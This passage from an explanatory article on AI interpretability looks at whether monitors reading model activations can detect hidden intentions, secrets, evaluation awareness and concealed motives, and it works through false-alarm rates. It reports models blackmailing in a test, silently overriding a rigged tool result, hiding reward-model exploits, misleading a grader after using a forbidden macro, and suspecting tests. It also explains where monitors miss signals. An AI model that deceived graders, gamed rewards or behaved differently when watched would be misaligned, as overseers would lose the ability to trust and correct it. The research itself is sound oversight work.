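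Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object first. They argue that a model told to think of an object just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that its object is a large African animal, and the user gives up. The model might reveal "a zebra" and then, if the user regenerates the reply, "a giraffe". If it had chosen an animal at the start, it would name the same one every time.

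Different replies are good evidence against a fixed choice, since the activity just before the reveal is the same each time. Identical replies would be weak evidence for a fixed choice, because after enough questions only one well-known animal may fit.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tests a simpler version, in which models secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model later assigned about 99.9% of its answer probability to that option. Without a stated choice, the supposed secret choice could change. Once the model had named an option, it later preferred that option in about 99% of branches, and its explanations also matched it. Asking a model about its secret choice can therefore create the commitment that the answer seems to reveal. According to the paper, the result doesn't show that models can't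 keep a hidden choice.

A model can easily keep an unspoken intention by writing the object down in a monologue that the user can't see, as Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote. Models that reason in writing before they reply can do this, so the argument is stronger for models that reply immediately.

If the argument is right about a given model, a 1% chance of blackmail means that blackmail is one of several continuations still open, and a random draw decides between them. A monitor that detected this chance would give a useful estimate of risk, but it wouldn't have uncovered a hidden intention.

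### When there is something to read

A real commitment may be readable only part of the time. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models that had to answer from one of two conflicting documents. In a Qwen model, a probe on layer 13 identified which document the model was following with an AUROC of 0.994, but only while the model was forming its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the start of the reply were much weaker. A monitor that checks the prompt before the model replies would probably miss much of this signal.

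The opposite problem arises if the model settles on an answer early. In a multiple-choice test, the ranking of the answers can stop changing well before the last layer. Similarly, a model that rules out blackmail in its first sentence of reasoning doesn't need to keep representing that option through the next thousand tokens.

A conditional intention may leave no trace in a model's activity until its condition arises. Suppose training has made a model insert a security flaw whenever a certain company's name appears. The disposition is in the model's weights, but the model's activity during a conversation about cooking may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

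Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, who had earlier trained a model to hide a secret word, studied such gaps more systematically in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained three families of models to use a secret while denying it. The first gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never states it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

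A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. On ordinary requests, it usually guessed better when it also received readings from the logit lens or from a sparse autoencoder, which, like a transcoder, breaks activity into features. The same readings from models without the secret didn't help, apart from a slight benefit in the Base64 case, so the useful information came from the secret rather than the tools.

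These tools helped less when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it, so the secret was present in the activity in only a fraction of the runs. The researchers had more success with a much simpler method, writing the beginning of the model's reply (for example, "My secret is:") and letting the model continue. This method and a similar one using the user's side of the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but not for the secret word.

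A reading that contains the secret may also contain a rival candidate. One tool, which finds the words whose input vectors most resemble the activity, sometimes returned words for both genders. The auditor then had two candidates and no way to tell which one guided the model's advice.

The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, which a real monitor wouldn't. Secrets that researchers implant can be unusually easy to read, too. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activity towards the secret, which made the internal tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word.

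### Turning activity into text

A list of words doesn't show what a model is doing with them. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces a few short paragraphs instead. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers take the vector $h$ at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description.
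3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and calculates a vector $\hat h$ from it.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when $\hat h$ is close to $h$, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

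The score doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The readable style comes from an earlier training stage, in which both copies learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. So when a description says the model is considering or suspecting something, some of that phrasing may come from those summaries. The two copies don't seem to have developed a private code, though, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

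Omitting a weak losing candidate also barely lowers the verbaliser's score. The vector in the Washington example is $3.0\,a + 2.6\,b$. If the average vector is zero, a description that mentions only Olympia can recover $3.0\,a$ but misses $2.6\,b$, so it scores $1 - 6.76/15.76 \approx 0.57$. If Seattle's part is only $0.5\,b$, the same description scores $1 - 0.25/9.25 \approx 0.97$. The verbaliser would therefore lose almost none of its score by leaving out a harmful action that comes a distant second.

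### Testing the descriptions

Because the reconstructor turns text into vectors, researchers can steer the model by editing a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activity mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed these to "mouse" and "house", calculated how the edit changed the reconstructed vector, and added that change to the model's activity. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The added vector may have carried two candidate words, or just the sound they share. Some of the lines were odd, and the steering worked only about half the time.

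Another experiment comes closer to showing a rejected action. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions referred to the reward and to a possible test, and portrayed the model as weighing odd and even answers without having committed to either. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd answers more often than when steered with a random vector.

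This shows that the network uses its representation of the reward. It doesn't confirm that the network was weighing both kinds of number, because the edit didn't change that part of the description. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

A losing candidate was easier to confirm in a test where Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. An attribution graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's output, and a stronger one for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation while reading the question. The losing candidate, 492, was the result the model should have disclosed. The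 descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

They warn that the descriptions often contain invented details. One description of the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. When they checked claims about the input text, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. But no one can check claims about the model's thinking against the text. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so given a vector that contains "affair" and "shutdown", it could add "blackmail" on its own.

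### Suspecting a test

The most extensive evidence concerns a belief rather than an intention. To measure how often Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test without writing that it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description for any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

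Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of awareness in 16% of tests of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. In a separate set of 50 coding sessions inside Anthropic, the method flagged two. Both were about designing evaluations, so this was another case of a tool picking up the topic of a conversation.

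Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers varied how test-like the situation was and checked whether the measure changed with it. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. These results make it likely that the measure tracks something real, but they don't show that 26% is an accurate rate. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, flagging every response with at least one such mention in 50 descriptions would flag about 5% of responses by mistake.

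The method also misses obvious cases. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a response that runs to thousands. Even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it.

In the run where the model didn't blackmail Kyle, it wrote nothing about a test, but one description read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If this suspicion is why the model held back, it might choose blackmail in a real company. The description doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's choice, but steering against it and counting how often the model then blackmails Kyle would test this directly.

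### One motivation behind many habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether their tool could uncover a hidden motivation. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from an earlier study. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. According to the paper, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the Claude model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

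Another Claude model acted as auditor, and it succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive that connected the habits.

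Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the midpoint of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned particular biases but not the reason for them. The motive therefore seems to be readable at one stage but not at a later one, so a monitor that reads only late layers could miss it.

It is also unclear where the motive was stored. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained information about the Oxford paper. It might mention the paper because the target's activity at that token contained it, or because the activity contained something about recipes and the verbaliser supplied the rest. An auditor can use the information either way, but only the first case would show that the motive was present in the target's activity. Applying the same verbaliser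 to an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help distinguish these cases. If the verbaliser still mentioned the paper, the information would be coming from the verbaliser itself.

In this audit, the target acted on its motive, as did Claude Mythos Preview in a case from its training. That model used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The descriptions suggest that it meant to mislead a grader. Both cases concern the unstated reason for something the model did, so they give weaker support to the idea that a monitor could detect a harmful candidate action that the model did not take.

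### One harmful plan in 10,000 conversations

Interest in such monitors is growing because models are putting less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's activity into text in some of its production monitors, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

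Rare events are hard to catch even with a good monitor. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful plan, and that a monitor detects 90% of these plans and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones. The chance that a flag is correct is

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

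or about 1 in 112. Goodfire mentions an investigation by Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. At that scale, false alarms alone would number about 4.8 million.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks. For a problem that occurs in 50% of runs, about 99% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

For rare plans, the value of a second check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

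| Evidence, per million conversations | Correct flags | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold (50% detected, 0.01% false alarms) | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Second monitor, equally good, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second monitor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| At least one harmful action in 100 continuations | 89 | 99 | 47% |

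Two monitors that respond to the topic of blackmail will both flag a user writing a thriller, so the fourth row may be more realistic than the third. Better lenses could reduce such errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens mainly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. They also filter out spurious words, but a faint losing candidate might look spurious and be removed too.

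The last row assumes that researchers resample each flagged conversation from the point where the monitor raised the alarm. If the plan is real, 5% of the continuations contain the harmful action, and otherwise 0.01% do. With 100 continuations per conversation, at least one harmful action appears in 99.4% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. This takes about a million continuations in total, as many as there were original conversations. Resampling also works if the model has no fixed intention, because it measures how often the action would happen. It fails if the plan depends on a condition that doesn't arise in any continuation.

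A natural language autoencoder suits this second stage better than the first. It generates about 500 tokens for each vector, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators would first have to select conversations using a probe that needs little compute. They could then look for descriptions that recur across neighbouring tokens and compare them with descriptions from a version of the conversation in which the harmful action is impossible.

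Removing the plan's representation and resampling would test whether the plan drives the behaviour. If the share of harmful continuations falls from 5% to almost nothing, but removing a random direction leaves it at 5%, the model was using the representation the monitor detected.
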